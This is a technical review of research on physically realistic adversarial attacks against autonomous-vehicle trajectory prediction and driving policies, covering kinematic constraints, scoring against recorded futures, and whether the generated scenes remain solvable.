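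Researchers usually test such attacks on a computer, and rarely on roads. They alter one vehicle's path in a recorded drive and give the result to the model. A failure is evidence about real traffic only if a real vehicle could have driven the altered path.

### Predicting where a vehicle will go

A trajectory prediction model takes the recent positions of nearby road users, measured at regular intervals, and predicts their likely future positions. Some models also use headings or a map. In the usual test on nuScenes, a large collection of recorded city drives, the model is given four positions half a second apart and predicts the next twelve, which cover six seconds.

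Researchers score the prediction against what the vehicle did next in the recording. If y(t) is the recorded position at step t, ŷ(t) the predicted one and T the number of predicted steps, the two standard scores are

average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖,

final displacement error (FDE) = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖.

A prediction that is off by 0.5, 1 and 3 metres at three successive steps has an ADE of 1.5 metres and an FDE of 3 metres.

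### Moving recorded points one at a time

A recorded path is a list of coordinates, and a car's position at one moment limits where it can be at the next. An attacker who changes each coordinate separately, as in an attack on pixels, could therefore produce a path that no car could drive. *DTP-Attack* (2026), an attack that needs only a model's output, names this limit as a main difference from attacks on images.

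Suppose a tracker records the position of a car on a straight road ten times a second. If an attacker moves one recorded point 0.5 metres to the left and leaves the others unchanged, the car would have to move sideways at 5 m/s for a tenth of a second and then return at the same speed. Its sideways velocity would change by 10 m/s within about 0.1 seconds, an acceleration of 100 m/s², or ten times that of gravity.

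A lasting shift is easier to drive. Suppose the car moves a distance d to the left and ends parallel to the lane. It accelerates sideways for half of the available time T and brakes sideways for the other half. If both are constant and equal to a, each half covers ½a(T/2)², so

d = aT²/4, and therefore a = 4d/T².

For a shift of 0.5 metres, a is 8 m/s² if the car has half a second and 0.5 m/s² if it has two seconds. The first is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, while the second is gentle. A perturbation budget of 0.5 metres allows both, along with the impossible zigzag.

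### The kinematic bicycle model

To rule out impossible motion, designers often use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one. Its state consists of the position (x, y), the heading θ and the speed v. Its controls are the acceleration a along the direction of travel and the curvature κ of the path, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. After a time step Δt, the new state is

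v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)κ(t)Δt

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t) cos θ(t) Δt

y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t) sin θ(t) Δt.

Some versions use the new speed and heading in the last two lines. At 10 m/s and a curvature of 0.02 per metre, the heading turns by 0.02 radians, or about 1.1°, in a tenth of a second. The car then moves 2 centimetres sideways in the next tenth. If an attacker can choose only the controls, moving one point also moves the points after it.

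Limits on the controls make the model useful. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) caps curvature at 0.2 per metre, acceleration and braking at 2 m/s², and lateral acceleration at 3 m/s². It also limits the speed and how quickly the curvature may change. Curvature equals the tangent of the front wheels' steering angle divided by the distance between the axles. If the axles are 2.7 metres apart, a curvature of 0.2 per metre (a turning radius of 5 metres) requires a steering angle of about 28°.

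Both limits on turning are necessary. Lateral acceleration is v²κ, so a curvature of 0.2 at 10 m/s would require 20 m/s². The cap of 3 m/s² reduces the permitted curvature at that speed to 0.03, a radius of 33 metres. At 1 m/s, the steering limits lateral acceleration to 0.2 m/s², so the car can't shift sideways by more than about 0.2 metres in two seconds. The acceleration cap alone would allow a shift of 0.5 metres in that time. A parked car can't move sideways at all.

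The model leaves out forces, so it doesn't account for tyre grip, load or ice. A path that satisfies its equations may still be undrivable on a wet road. The designer also chooses the caps rather than taking them from a particular car.

### Four ways of staying within the limits

*AdvSim*, by Wang and colleagues, attacked complete driving systems, from the laser scanner to the planned route, and measured collisions instead of prediction error. For each attacking vehicle, it sampled 200,000 motions from the bicycle model and discarded any that left the road, hit another road user or would have hit the test car on its recorded path. A search program then proposed new accelerations and curvatures, and *AdvSim* replaced each proposal with the nearest remaining motion, a step called projection onto a feasible set.

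Across four driving systems, the attack raised the average share of scenes in which the planned route led to a collision within five seconds from 13.9% to 32.8%. Projection guarantees that every tested path meets the limits, but the search can find only paths in the sample. When more vehicles attacked one of the systems together, its collision rate rose slightly, from 32.0% with one vehicle to 33.5% with two, then fell to 26.9% with five. The researchers suggest that the finite samples made good combinations of paths harder to find.

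In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) required speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration to stay within three standard deviations of their means in the test data. (This is a different group from the one that modelled attacks on observations.) They also let no point move by more than 1 metre, which keeps a car of ordinary width in its lane if it starts in the middle. If a change broke a limit, the program multiplied the whole change by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that satisfied all the limits.

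Averaged over three models and three datasets, ADE rose by 167% and FDE by 150%. In one case, a car drove alongside the test car and shifted its own path by at most 0.5 metres over three seconds. The average leftward error of the prediction rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the planning software responded to the apparent lane change by braking at 12 m/s². Few road cars can brake that hard, so the attacking path was probably more realistic than the braking.

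A drawback of rescaling is that one bad point shrinks the change everywhere. The limits also treat speed and sideways motion separately, so they can miss impossible combinations of the two. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found in *AdvDO* that some paths from this attack turned almost 90 degrees within a short distance. They also point out that positions half a second apart are too sparse to estimate acceleration reliably. If a car moves from the middle of its lane to 0.5 metres left in half a second and returns in the next half-second, the three positions give an estimated sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². A car that starts and ends this movement parallel to the lane actually needs at least 8 m/s².

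*AdvDO* first searches for a sequence of realistic accelerations and curvatures that takes a simulated car through the recorded points. It then alters these controls and recalculates the path. The car's motion follows a bicycle model, which is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in any control would affect the prediction error and use the result to guide the search. One penalty keeps the path within about 1 metre of the original, and another discourages collisions.

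Cao and colleagues ran their attack and the rescaling attack on two models, AgentFormer and Trajectron++, using nuScenes. They also ran a corrected version of the rescaling attack that used the limits from *AdvSim*. The table gives the ADE in metres.

| Model | No attack | Rescaling, data limits | Rescaling, corrected limits | *AdvDO*, last state fixed | *AdvDO*, first state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
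| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

Between 9% and 14% of the paths from the original rescaling attack broke the curvature limit. The corrected version broke none, but it raised the error by at most 0.07 metres. *AdvDO* also stayed within the curvature limit and found much larger errors, so the small rise came from a weak search and doesn't show that the models are robust. An attack can overstate a model's weakness by using impossible paths, or understate it by handling the limits badly.

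*AdvDO*'s stronger version starts the path as recorded but lets it end somewhere else. The weaker version keeps the car's recorded state at the moment of prediction and changes only how the car got there.

The fourth method, *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024), first searches for a path that misleads the model, with no limit except the 1-metre cap. That path may be impossible to drive, so it serves only as a guide for a simulated car. The car repeatedly steers towards a point on the guide two seconds' travel ahead, and the curvature of its path can change only gradually. If the point is a distance p away and offset sideways by ϑ, the car aims for a curvature of 2ϑ/p². At 10 m/s, p is 20 metres, so an offset of 0.5 metres gives a curvature of 2 × 0.5/20² = 0.0025 per metre, or a lateral acceleration of 0.25 m/s².

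The smooth steering is consistent with the low accelerations Yin and colleagues report. None of their paths required more than 1.8 m/s², while about 10% of the rescaling attack's paths exceeded 6 m/s², which they take as the usual limit for an ordinary car. ADE rose by 120% and FDE by 82%.

The simulated car's path ends at the first position of the recorded future, so that the altered and original paths join smoothly. But the method uses one average speed and samples the new path at equal intervals. If the intervals are equal distances, a car that was braking in the recording now moves at a constant speed and has to slow down abruptly where the paths meet.

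We can't rank the attacks by the percentages in these papers, because the studies used different scenes and scoring and had different baseline errors. With no attack, the ADE of Trajectron++ without a map on nuScenes was 5.31 metres in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 2.10 in the one by Cao and colleagues and 3.84 in the one by Yin and colleagues. The same rise in metres would therefore be a much larger percentage in the study by Cao and colleagues than in the one by Zhang and colleagues.

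### Constraining the future as well

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) object that these attacks on prediction alter a vehicle's past trajectory without changing its recorded future. They describe a driver who intends to turn left across the path of an oncoming self-driving car. An attack alters the driver's approach until the model predicts that the driver will go straight on. But after the altered approach, the driver may be going too fast or be at the wrong angle to make the turn. If so, the prediction is correct and the attack has not caused an error.

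Earlier attacks partly addressed this problem. Zhang and colleagues checked their limits on the altered part and the three recorded points after it, and *SA-Attack* joins its path to the recorded future. *AdvDO*'s weaker version goes further by keeping the car's recorded state, from which it can still drive its recorded future. Judging by the table, this requirement removes more than half of the added error. However, none of these attacks altered the future and limited it together with the past.

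To do this, Schumann and colleagues first recover the controls from the recorded positions by running the bicycle model's equations backwards. They calculate speed from the distance between successive points, acceleration from the change in speed, and curvature from the change in heading. Because there are no earlier points, they assume that speed and heading are constant over the first two steps. They also detect when a car is reversing, because a switch between forward and reverse would otherwise be treated as an impossibly sharp turn.

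The attack then changes the controls for both the past and the future. At each step, it can add or subtract up to 2 m/s² of acceleration and 0.05 per metre of curvature. The resulting curvature must stay between −0.2 and 0.2 per metre, and the resulting acceleration must stay within the dataset's range. Lateral acceleration has no separate cap. At 15 m/s, an added curvature of 0.05 per metre would alone require 11 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so these limits suit the slow turns in the experiment better than motorway driving.

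To keep the manoeuvre the same, the researchers add a penalty of −ln(0.9 − d), where d is the distance in metres from the original path. The penalty grows without limit as d approaches 0.9, and the program shortens any step that would cross that limit. A car 1.7 metres wide has 0.9 metres on either side when centred in a 3.5-metre lane. For past positions, one version measures d from where the car was at the same moment. For future positions, d is the distance to the nearest point on the original path, so the car may run early or late but must stay within 0.9 metres of that path.

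The test used the prediction model Trajectron++ and L-GAP, a dataset from a driving simulator in which 16 people made left turns in front of or behind an oncoming self-driving car. The researchers attacked 1,024 of these turns. They trained the model on L-GAP and nuScenes together so that its training included other manoeuvres. The model used the past 1.2 seconds of motion to predict the next 1.2 seconds, starting from a moment when the oncoming car could only just stop before the junction. Every attack in the table is designed to maximise ADE and can shift each past position by at most 0.9 metres.

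| What the attack changed | ADE | Largest shift in the past | Mean acceleration | Mean curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | – | 0.5 m/s² | 0.006 per m |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 0.770 m | 53.4 m/s² | 20.9 per m |
| Positions, with rescaling | 3.073 m | 0.714 m | 49.4 m/s² | 20.1 per m |
| Controls, future free | 1.030 m | 0.841 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.006 per m |
| Controls, future limited | 0.250 m | 0.150 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.005 per m |

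A curvature of 20 per metre is a turning radius of 5 centimetres. The attacks on positions caused by far the largest errors, but no car could drive their paths. The maximum shift in the car's position was slightly smaller for these impossible paths than for the drivable path in the fourth row, so distance alone can't identify which paths are drivable. Schumann and colleagues conclude that the drops in performance usually reported are probably due in large part to inputs that are physically impossible and unlike the training data.

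When the attack aimed to increase ADE, limiting the future reduced the ADE from 1.030 to 0.250 metres. When it aimed to increase FDE instead, the same limits reduced the ADE only from 1.059 to 0.581 metres. That is more than twice the ADE that the first attack achieved under those limits, so the first attack's search had evidently missed much better solutions.

The researchers also introduced a "false negative collision attack", which is designed to make the attacking car hit the self-driving car while the model predicts an ordinary turn. When the attack changed the controls, 72% of the altered futures collided with the self-driving car's recorded path, compared with about 2% of the model's predictions. The researchers think this creates a dangerous false sense of safety.

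The result is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. Even where the altered past was furthest from the recorded one, the gap averaged less than 8 centimetres, and the published figures for this version were computed without the limit on the future path. The car behaves almost exactly as in an ordinary turn until the moment of prediction, and then heads for a collision. A person who saw the same approach would presumably predict an ordinary turn too. As with the robot whose two starting points gave identical readings, the record doesn't contain the information needed to answer. The attack does show that a car can't stay safe by planning only for what other drivers will probably do, though whether the car doing the planning could still have avoided the crash is a separate question.

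### Is the recorded future still the right answer?

If an attack shifts a car 0.5 metres to the left and the car then continues straight ahead, a model that predicts this path perfectly has an ADE of 0.5 metres, because ADE compares the prediction with the original recording, in which the car was not shifted. To return to its recorded line in half a second and end up parallel to the lane, the car would need a lateral acceleration of 8 m/s².

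The label oracle here is the recording, which shows what the car did after the original path, not the altered one. That recorded future would still be the correct label if the attacker had only falsified the tracker's data, because the real car would still drive as recorded. But these papers mostly describe an attacker who drives the altered path, which changes what can happen next.

Schumann and colleagues make the same criticism of attacks that don't constrain the future. They argue that comparing a prediction from such an altered past with the recorded future gives no meaningful information about robustness. Yet their own ADE and FDE compare predictions with the original future, not the altered one. Their constraint on the future keeps the original path reachable, but it doesn't make the original positions correct for the altered past.

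An altered car's future can differ greatly from the recorded one. If the driver accelerates 2 m/s² harder than recorded for the half-second before the prediction starts, the car is then 0.25 metres ahead of its recorded position and travelling 1 m/s faster. If the extra speed stays constant on a straight road, the car is 0.35 metres ahead after 0.1 seconds and 1.45 metres ahead after 1.2 seconds. This change is permitted because the car never leaves its line. A perfect prediction of the altered car's motion, scored against the recorded future, would have an ADE of 0.90 metres and an FDE of 1.45 metres.

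The published averages suggest that this effect matters. In the eight attacks that changed the controls to maximise ADE or FDE, ADE rose by between 0.9 and 1.2 times the largest shift in the past path. In the last row of the table, for example, ADE rose by 0.135 metres and the largest shift was 0.150 metres. A model that correctly continued from the car's new position would produce a rise of about that size. In the attacks on positions, with or without rescaling, ADE rose by between 3.5 and 5 times the shift, so the model clearly overreacted to the impossible motion. The reported errors for the drivable paths can't be assumed to be the model's own, although a real mistake could be equally large, so the figures don't prove that the model handled those paths well.

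The same doubt applies to *AdvDO*'s stronger version, in which the car may end up somewhere new. The weaker version avoids the problem because the car is in its recorded state when the model makes its prediction. The smaller rise of 0.34 to 0.60 metres in the weaker version's column is therefore better evidence of a weakness than the rise of 1.32 to 1.61 metres in the next column.

An evaluator could instead score the prediction against the altered future. This removes the outdated positions, but the new ones come from the attack program rather than a driver, and in the attacks on ADE they mainly had to stay near the original line. A car in a given state can usually brake, continue or turn, so several futures may be equally correct. It might be fairer to check whether the model predicted the right manoeuvre, or whether its predictions included a drivable future that fits the driver's intention.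 Comparing the results with those for harmless changes of the same size would also help.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) uses the 2025 attack on the grounds that it is the only available method that produces realistic attacks and preserves the vehicle's original behaviour. That claim is debatable, since *AdvDO*'s weaker version and *SA-Attack* also address this problem.

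### Drivable, but still not a fair test

A car could weave half a metre from side to side every few seconds and stay well within its physical limits, but most drivers don't do this, and a driver behind such a car would have reason to be wary. Zhang and colleagues found that their attacking paths often changed speed or acceleration, so they built a detector that flags paths whose acceleration varies too much. It caught 88% of the attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths. Plausibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a strict rule would exclude many normal paths along with the attacks.

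A drivable path may still be illegal. Cao and colleagues showed 50 of their altered paths to five licensed drivers, who judged an average of 2.2 to break traffic rules. The researchers criticise another method for producing a car that drives on the wrong side of the road, which they consider unlikely in real traffic. But drivers do sometimes end up on the wrong side, and a self-driving car has to respond sensibly. A designer can reasonably exclude illegal paths from a test of ordinary traffic, but a test of safety against a hostile driver should keep them, because such a driver has no reason to obey the rules.

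The hardest case is a path that indicates a different intention. The 0.5-metre shift over two seconds begins with a lateral acceleration of 0.5 m/s² for one second. A full lane change of 3.5 metres can begin the same way and take 5.3 seconds. The two paths are identical for the first second, so a model that predicts a lane change at that point may have made the better prediction. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that if the alteration is large, a new prediction may reflect a change in the meaning of the past trajectory rather than a weakness in the model.

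φ should return the driver's manoeuvre, but all of these attacks use distance instead. The 0.9-metre limit keeps a car in its lane, but the driver can change manoeuvre without leaving the lane. Distance from the line also ignores timing, which can matter as much as direction. In the left-turn scenes, a car that turns in front of the oncoming vehicle and one that waits and turns behind it may follow the same line. The short recordings and the cap on acceleration leave little room for such a switch, but a longer prediction would leave more.

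Limits drawn from data introduce a different error because they describe what drivers did in one collection of recordings, not what a car can do. The range of three standard deviations deliberately excludes outliers. If the readings were normally distributed, about 0.3% would fall outside it. A path with 30 independent readings, say five quantities at six moments, would then have about an 8% chance of breaking at least one limit before anyone altered it. No rescaling factor works for such a path, not even zero, so the attack can't use it.

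The excluded paths are likely to include emergency stops and sudden swerves, which are rare, drivable and especially important for a self-driving car to predict. Fixed limits can exclude them too. *AdvSim* caps braking at 2 m/s², which rules out any emergency stop, although Yin and colleagues put the usual maximum for an ordinary car at 6 m/s².

Limits taken from data can also be too loose. The largest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², while Cao and colleagues put the maximum for a top sports car at about 10 m/s². Measurement errors can produce such values. If a tracker records positions ten times a second, 1-centimetre errors in alternating directions look like an acceleration of 4 m/s². L-GAP also contains real extremes, because some of the simulated drives ended in collisions. Schumann and colleagues suggest that this is partly why rescaling to the data did so little to make the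 paths drivable. They propose basing the limits on a quantile, the value that a chosen share of readings stays below, and raising them only for recordings that already exceed it. This would keep an unusual recorded manoeuvre in the test without allowing the same extremes elsewhere.

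## Can the task still be completed after the attack?

A self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s with traffic on both sides. A slower car, doing 10 m/s, crosses into its lane 5 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s², the self-driving car would need a gap of 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres to match the slower car's speed, so the cars collide. Once the slower car had crossed over, no driver could have avoided the crash. The slower car's path was drivable and the sensors reported it correctly, but we learn little about the policy under test from the fact that it crashed. We learn slightly more from the crash's severity, since a car that brakes hits at a relative speed of 6.3 m/s and one that doesn't hits at 10 m/s.

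Programs that search only for collisions easily produce unsolvable scenes, in which no policy could complete the task. To exclude these scenes, a designer has to know whether the task is still solvable. Nobody can try every policy, so researchers estimate the answer with trained agents, formulas, planners or expert drivers, any of which can be wrong.

### How well could the best policy do?

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, define solvability by a threshold on return. They describe each environment by a parameter θ, such as the friction of a robot's joints or the layout of a room, which the agent can't observe directly. U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in that environment, and BR(θ), the best response, is the policy that earns the most there. The λ-feasible set contains the environments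 in which a best response earns at least λ:

F^λ = { θ ∈ Θ : U(BR(θ), θ) ≥ λ },

where Θ contains every environment the attacker could choose.

Lanier and colleagues use this set to train an agent against an attacker who picks the environment and receives a large penalty for picking an infeasible one. In their simplest example, a robot decides whether to look for a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of them locked, and loses points for a failed attempt. Without the penalty, the attacker chooses the locked cabinet and the robot learns never to look. With a penalty of 500, the attacker chooses the harder of the other two cabinets and the robot learns always to look.

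In most environments nobody knows the best response, so the researchers approximate it. In each round, their program adds a few random environments and trains a separate policy in each. If that policy earns less than λ, the program treats the environment as infeasible. It then computes the most damaging mixture of feasible environments found so far and trains the agent against that mixture.

The choice of λ determines which failures count. In a test called Lava World, the agent stands on a small platform surrounded by lava and has to find a goal it can't see. Each step without reaching the goal gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of −15, even if the goal is there. With λ at −10, only the goals on the platform are feasible. At −20, every goal would be feasible, because an agent that stands still gets a total reward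 of −20. At −2, a goal four steps away would be infeasible, although the agent can walk to it for a total reward of −3.

Without the restriction, the attacker always put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in at once because searching for 20 steps was penalized more than entering the lava. An agent trained on randomly placed goals learned the same behaviour, since most possible locations were lava. The agent trained with the restriction did best on the hardest goals on the platform.

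Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated walking robots, each with three values of λ. The attacker chose how hard to push the robot's body. An unrestricted attacker chose impossible pushes and the robots failed to learn. Two methods that ignore λ did well in only a few cases, at the highest thresholds for two of the robots.

The researchers could calculate the feasible set exactly in Lava World. For the walking robots, they divided the possible pushes into 121 combinations, trained seven policies on each using the same learning settings as the agent under test, and averaged their returns. If that learning method can't learn to handle a difficult push, the push counts as infeasible in both training and the final evaluation, even if another method could handle it. The attacker then has to avoid that push, so the agent never practises on it.

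### Keeping a share of the achievable return

A fixed λ applies to a whole episode, so it doesn't limit how badly an attack may damage one critical moment. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* sets a limit for every state and action instead. For a state s and an action a, an attack ξ is α-reward-preserving if

Q\*\_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q\*\_worst(s, a) + α [Q\*(s, a) − Q\*\_worst(s, a)].

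Here Q\* is the best achievable return without an attack, Q\*\_worst is the best achievable return against the strongest permitted attack, and Q\*\_ξ is the return a policy adapted to ξ could achieve. If the best return is 100 without an attack and 20 in the worst case, then at α = 0.5 the achievable return under attack must be at least 20 + 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 60. An attack that leaves 65 achievable is therefore admissible, but one that leaves 55 is not. At α = 0 every permitted attack is admissible, and at α = 1 the best return must stay at 100.

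The requirement is about how well the best policy can do after the attack, so the agent being tested may do much worse. As with the boxes in the corridor, the loss that no policy could avoid is due to the attack, and only the rest is due to the agent.

The threshold also depends on the worst case. If the designer permits stronger attacks and the worst-case return falls from 20 to 0, the threshold falls from 60 to 50, and the attack that leaves a return of 55 becomes admissible. Permitting stronger attacks therefore also weakens the guarantee for milder ones.

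An attack can leave enough return achievable to satisfy the constraint and still make the task impossible. Suppose a delivery robot can earn up to 60 points for distance covered and 40 for handing over the parcel. An attack that prevents the handover can still leave 60 points achievable, so it satisfies the constraint at α = 0.5 even though the robot can't complete the delivery. To keep the task solvable, a designer has to choose a reward and an α such that an agent can't earn the required return without completing the task.

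The researchers use the example of a narrow bridge to explain the limit for each state. If there is another route, an attacker may disturb the agent heavily near the bridge, and a robust agent should learn to go around. If the bridge is the only route, the attack there must be weak enough for a good agent to cross. In a small grid world, a standard robust method produced an agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the agent trained using the method with α = 0.3 still reached it.

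Larger problems have no known optimal policy, so the researchers use a reference policy, a copy of the agent that changes more slowly during training. A neural network estimates the reference policy's return under attacks of different strengths, and the program finds the strongest attack that meets the threshold. It then draws the actual strength at random, deliberately letting a small share of attacks exceed that limit.

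A truly reward-preserving attack can fail this approximate test, although the researchers state that all such attacks pass. For example, the reference policy may earn 5 under an attack against which an adapted policy could learn to earn 90. The test can also accept an attack that isn't reward-preserving. If the reference policy earns 70 without an attack and 10 in its own worst case, its threshold at α = 0.5 is only 40, and an attack that leaves the best policy less than 60 can pass.

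The neural-network experiments tested only observation attacks on one simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. For a fixed policy, lower values of α led to stronger attacks and lower returns, as intended. The researchers then trained agents for 30 million steps. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best. The agent trained with α = 0.6 earned more than one trained on attacks of random strength, both without an attack and at every tested strength. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. The results, from three training runs per setting, support the method as a way to train agents, but they don't show how often the best policy could still achieve the required return under the selected attacks.

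### States from which a crash is avoidable

In driving, the usual requirement is simpler, because the car only has to stay clear of other vehicles. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, use this to define a largest feasible region for the tested car. Let h(s) be −1 if every other vehicle is farther away than a safety threshold, and a positive number if one is closer. Then

V\*(s) = the minimum, over all driving policies, of the largest h reached from s onwards.

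If V\*(s) ≤ 0, some policy lets the tested car keep its distance for the rest of the drive, and s belongs to the region. In the cut-in scene, if the slower car holds its speed and we count only contact as a violation, the boundary is at 8.3 metres. The boundary moves if the slower car also brakes. The minimum covers only the tested car's policies, so the region depends on an assumption about what the other cars will do.

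Chen and colleagues learn V\* from recorded simulator drives by several driving programs, both safe and unsafe, because drives by one fixed program would show only the states from which that program escapes. They then train an attacking car to approach the tested car. The attacker receives its usual reward while the tested car is inside the region and will stay there at the next step. Otherwise, its training favours actions that return the tested car to the region.

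The table gives results for one tested car at simulated junctions in two towns. The infeasible ratio measures how often that car was outside the learned region. KING is an earlier attack that optimises the other cars' paths.

| Attack | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible ratio, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible ratio, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% | 66.0% | – | – |
| No feasibility limit | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
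| Fixed penalty for leaving the region | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| *FREA* | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

The method removed most of the collisions but a much smaller share of the supposedly infeasible situations. In Town05 the infeasible ratio fell only from 35.6% to 31.1%. That ratio was also about six times the collision rate, so leaving the region apparently often didn't lead to a crash. Part of the reason is that h counts a near miss as a violation, but errors in the learned region could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the region changes with the training settings, mainly because their data was limited, and that their attacking cars tend to break traffic rules.

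A collision rate of 5% may also mean that the attack is mild. In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to keep the scenes solvable while losing fewer collisions. They train a model on recorded traffic to predict which of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate a human driver would choose next. At each step, their method takes the 20 most likely moves for the attacking car, discards any that would leave the tested car outside its largest feasible region, and selects the one that brings the two cars closest together.

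Cui and colleagues tested each of 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset twice. First, the tested car repeated its recorded path without reacting, which gave the collision rate. Then a program called DiffusionPlanner drove the car, and the solution rate is the share of scenes it handled safely. The last two columns measure how far the attacker's speeds and accelerations differ from recorded traffic, so lower numbers mean more realistic driving.

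| Attack | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed difference | Acceleration difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 | 0.614 |
| *FREA* | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 | 0.566 |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 | 0.508 |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 | 0.603 |
| *SaFeR* without the region | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 | 0.501 |
| *SaFeR* | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |

A useful test scene has to cause a crash in the first run and be avoidable in the second. The two rates don't give the share of scenes that meet both conditions, but they limit it. If both rates describe the same scenes, the share for *SaFeR* is at least 76.1 + 86.5 − 100 = 62.6%. The share for every other attack is at most 55%, because it can't exceed the lower of that attack's two rates. On a second dataset, nuPlan, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 55.8% for *SaFeR*, while the maximum for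 SAFE-SIM is 61.5%, so *SaFeR*'s lead there is uncertain.

Limiting the choice to the 10 most likely moves lowered the collision rate to 20.3%. Allowing 50 raised it to 79.4% but tripled the speed difference to 0.495.

A better planner might have avoided some of ADV-BMT's collisions, so the low solution rate doesn't establish Cui and colleagues' conclusion that most of them were theoretically unavoidable. DiffusionPlanner also drove the car in a third of the data used to learn *SaFeR*'s feasible region. The region may therefore describe that planner's abilities especially well, which would favour *SaFeR* in a test that uses the same planner.

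### Scenes that are solvable but still defeat the policy

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ScenePilot* that *FREA*'s region depends on the controller, so it can exclude states from which a better driver would escape. This criticism applies to the learned estimate, since the region's definition already covers every policy. They aim to generate scenes in the narrow band where a crash is physically avoidable but the tested driving system still crashes.

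They use two scores to find this band. A neural network φ estimates the risk that the tested system will crash, and a formula σ estimates whether a crash is physically avoidable. The formula starts from the distance two cars need if both brake as hard as possible, then allows for how far they could move along the other axis before impact. A negative σ means no braking or steering should be able to prevent the crash.

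The formula can be too strict. If both cars in the cut-in scene can brake at 6 m/s², the tested car needs 33.3 metres to stop and the slower car needs 8.3, so the required gap is 25 metres before any allowance for steering. But a gap of 8.3 metres is enough if the slower car keeps moving. The formula can also be too lenient, because it assumes that the driver reacts instantly. With a half-second delay, the tested car closes another 5 metres before it starts to brake. The formula also covers only the two cars, so a swerve into a third car can count as an escape.

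The band's formal definition has another gap because it sums σ over the drive, with later moments weighted less. Ignoring those weights, nine moments at 0.5 and one at −1 add up to 3.5, so the drive counts as feasible even though one moment was infeasible. Ruan and colleagues correct for this by training the attacker to make the scene feasible again when σ is below the threshold at the current or next step, and to increase the risk otherwise.

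Across eight types of traffic scene, *ScenePilot* caused collisions in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the next best method. Ruan and colleagues also report that ScenePilot produced fewer physically impossible moments than ChatScene, excluding the last 0.8 seconds before impact. However, they measured this with σ, the score they had also used to train the attacker.

Running other driving systems in the same scenes gives better evidence that the crashes were avoidable. Ruan and colleagues replayed 100 left-turn scenes with seven systems. The collision rates were 11% for the simulator's autopilot, 15% and 16% for two neural driving systems, 77% for a rule-based agent, and between 57% and 88% for three simple learned controllers. Because the autopilot completed 89 scenes without a crash, crashes were avoidable in at least those 89. One neural system had no collisions in KING's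 scenes, so by the same test crashes were avoidable in all of them, even though KING had a 76.7% collision rate in the study by Chen and colleagues. A high collision rate for one driver therefore doesn't show that an attack produces impossible scenes.

The main test used the same three simple controllers, which receive only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turning and whether there is a vehicle in front. These numbers may not reflect a car approaching from the side, so a scene can be physically solvable even when the controller gets no warning.

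The training results suggest that this was not the main problem. Ruan and colleagues trained one of the controllers further on their generated scenes and tested it on routes it had not seen. Its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's scenes, and its overall driving score rose. The same four numbers were evidently enough to avoid most of the crashes. Training on *ScenePilot*'s scenes gave a better result than training on ChatScene's for lane changes (12.5% against 55%), but a worse one for obstacles on a straight road (20% against 5%).

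### Searching for a way out

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, a system that starts from recorded traffic and changes the other cars' movements until one of them hits the tested car. It then keeps those movements nearly fixed and searches for a path that lets the tested car avoid the collision, whereas a score can only estimate whether such a path exists. If the search fails, the researchers discard the scene. Both steps use a model of ordinary traffic to keep the movements realistic and a bicycle model to keep them drivable.

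Rempe and colleagues tested a planner that follows fixed rules. It crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones. The search found a way to avoid 86.8% of the crashes in the altered scenes, so about 24% of the attempts produced a crash that was shown to be avoidable. They also compared STRIVE with an attack that used the bicycle model but no traffic model, testing both against a car that repeated its recorded path. In scenes where both attacks caused a crash, the search found a solution for 83.5% of STRIVE's crashes and 73.4% of the other attack's. STRIVE's attacking cars also drove more plausibly. Their average acceleration was 0.98 m/s², compared with 2.00 m/s² for the other attack, and they had fewer collisions with areas outside the road (10.8% against 16.5%).

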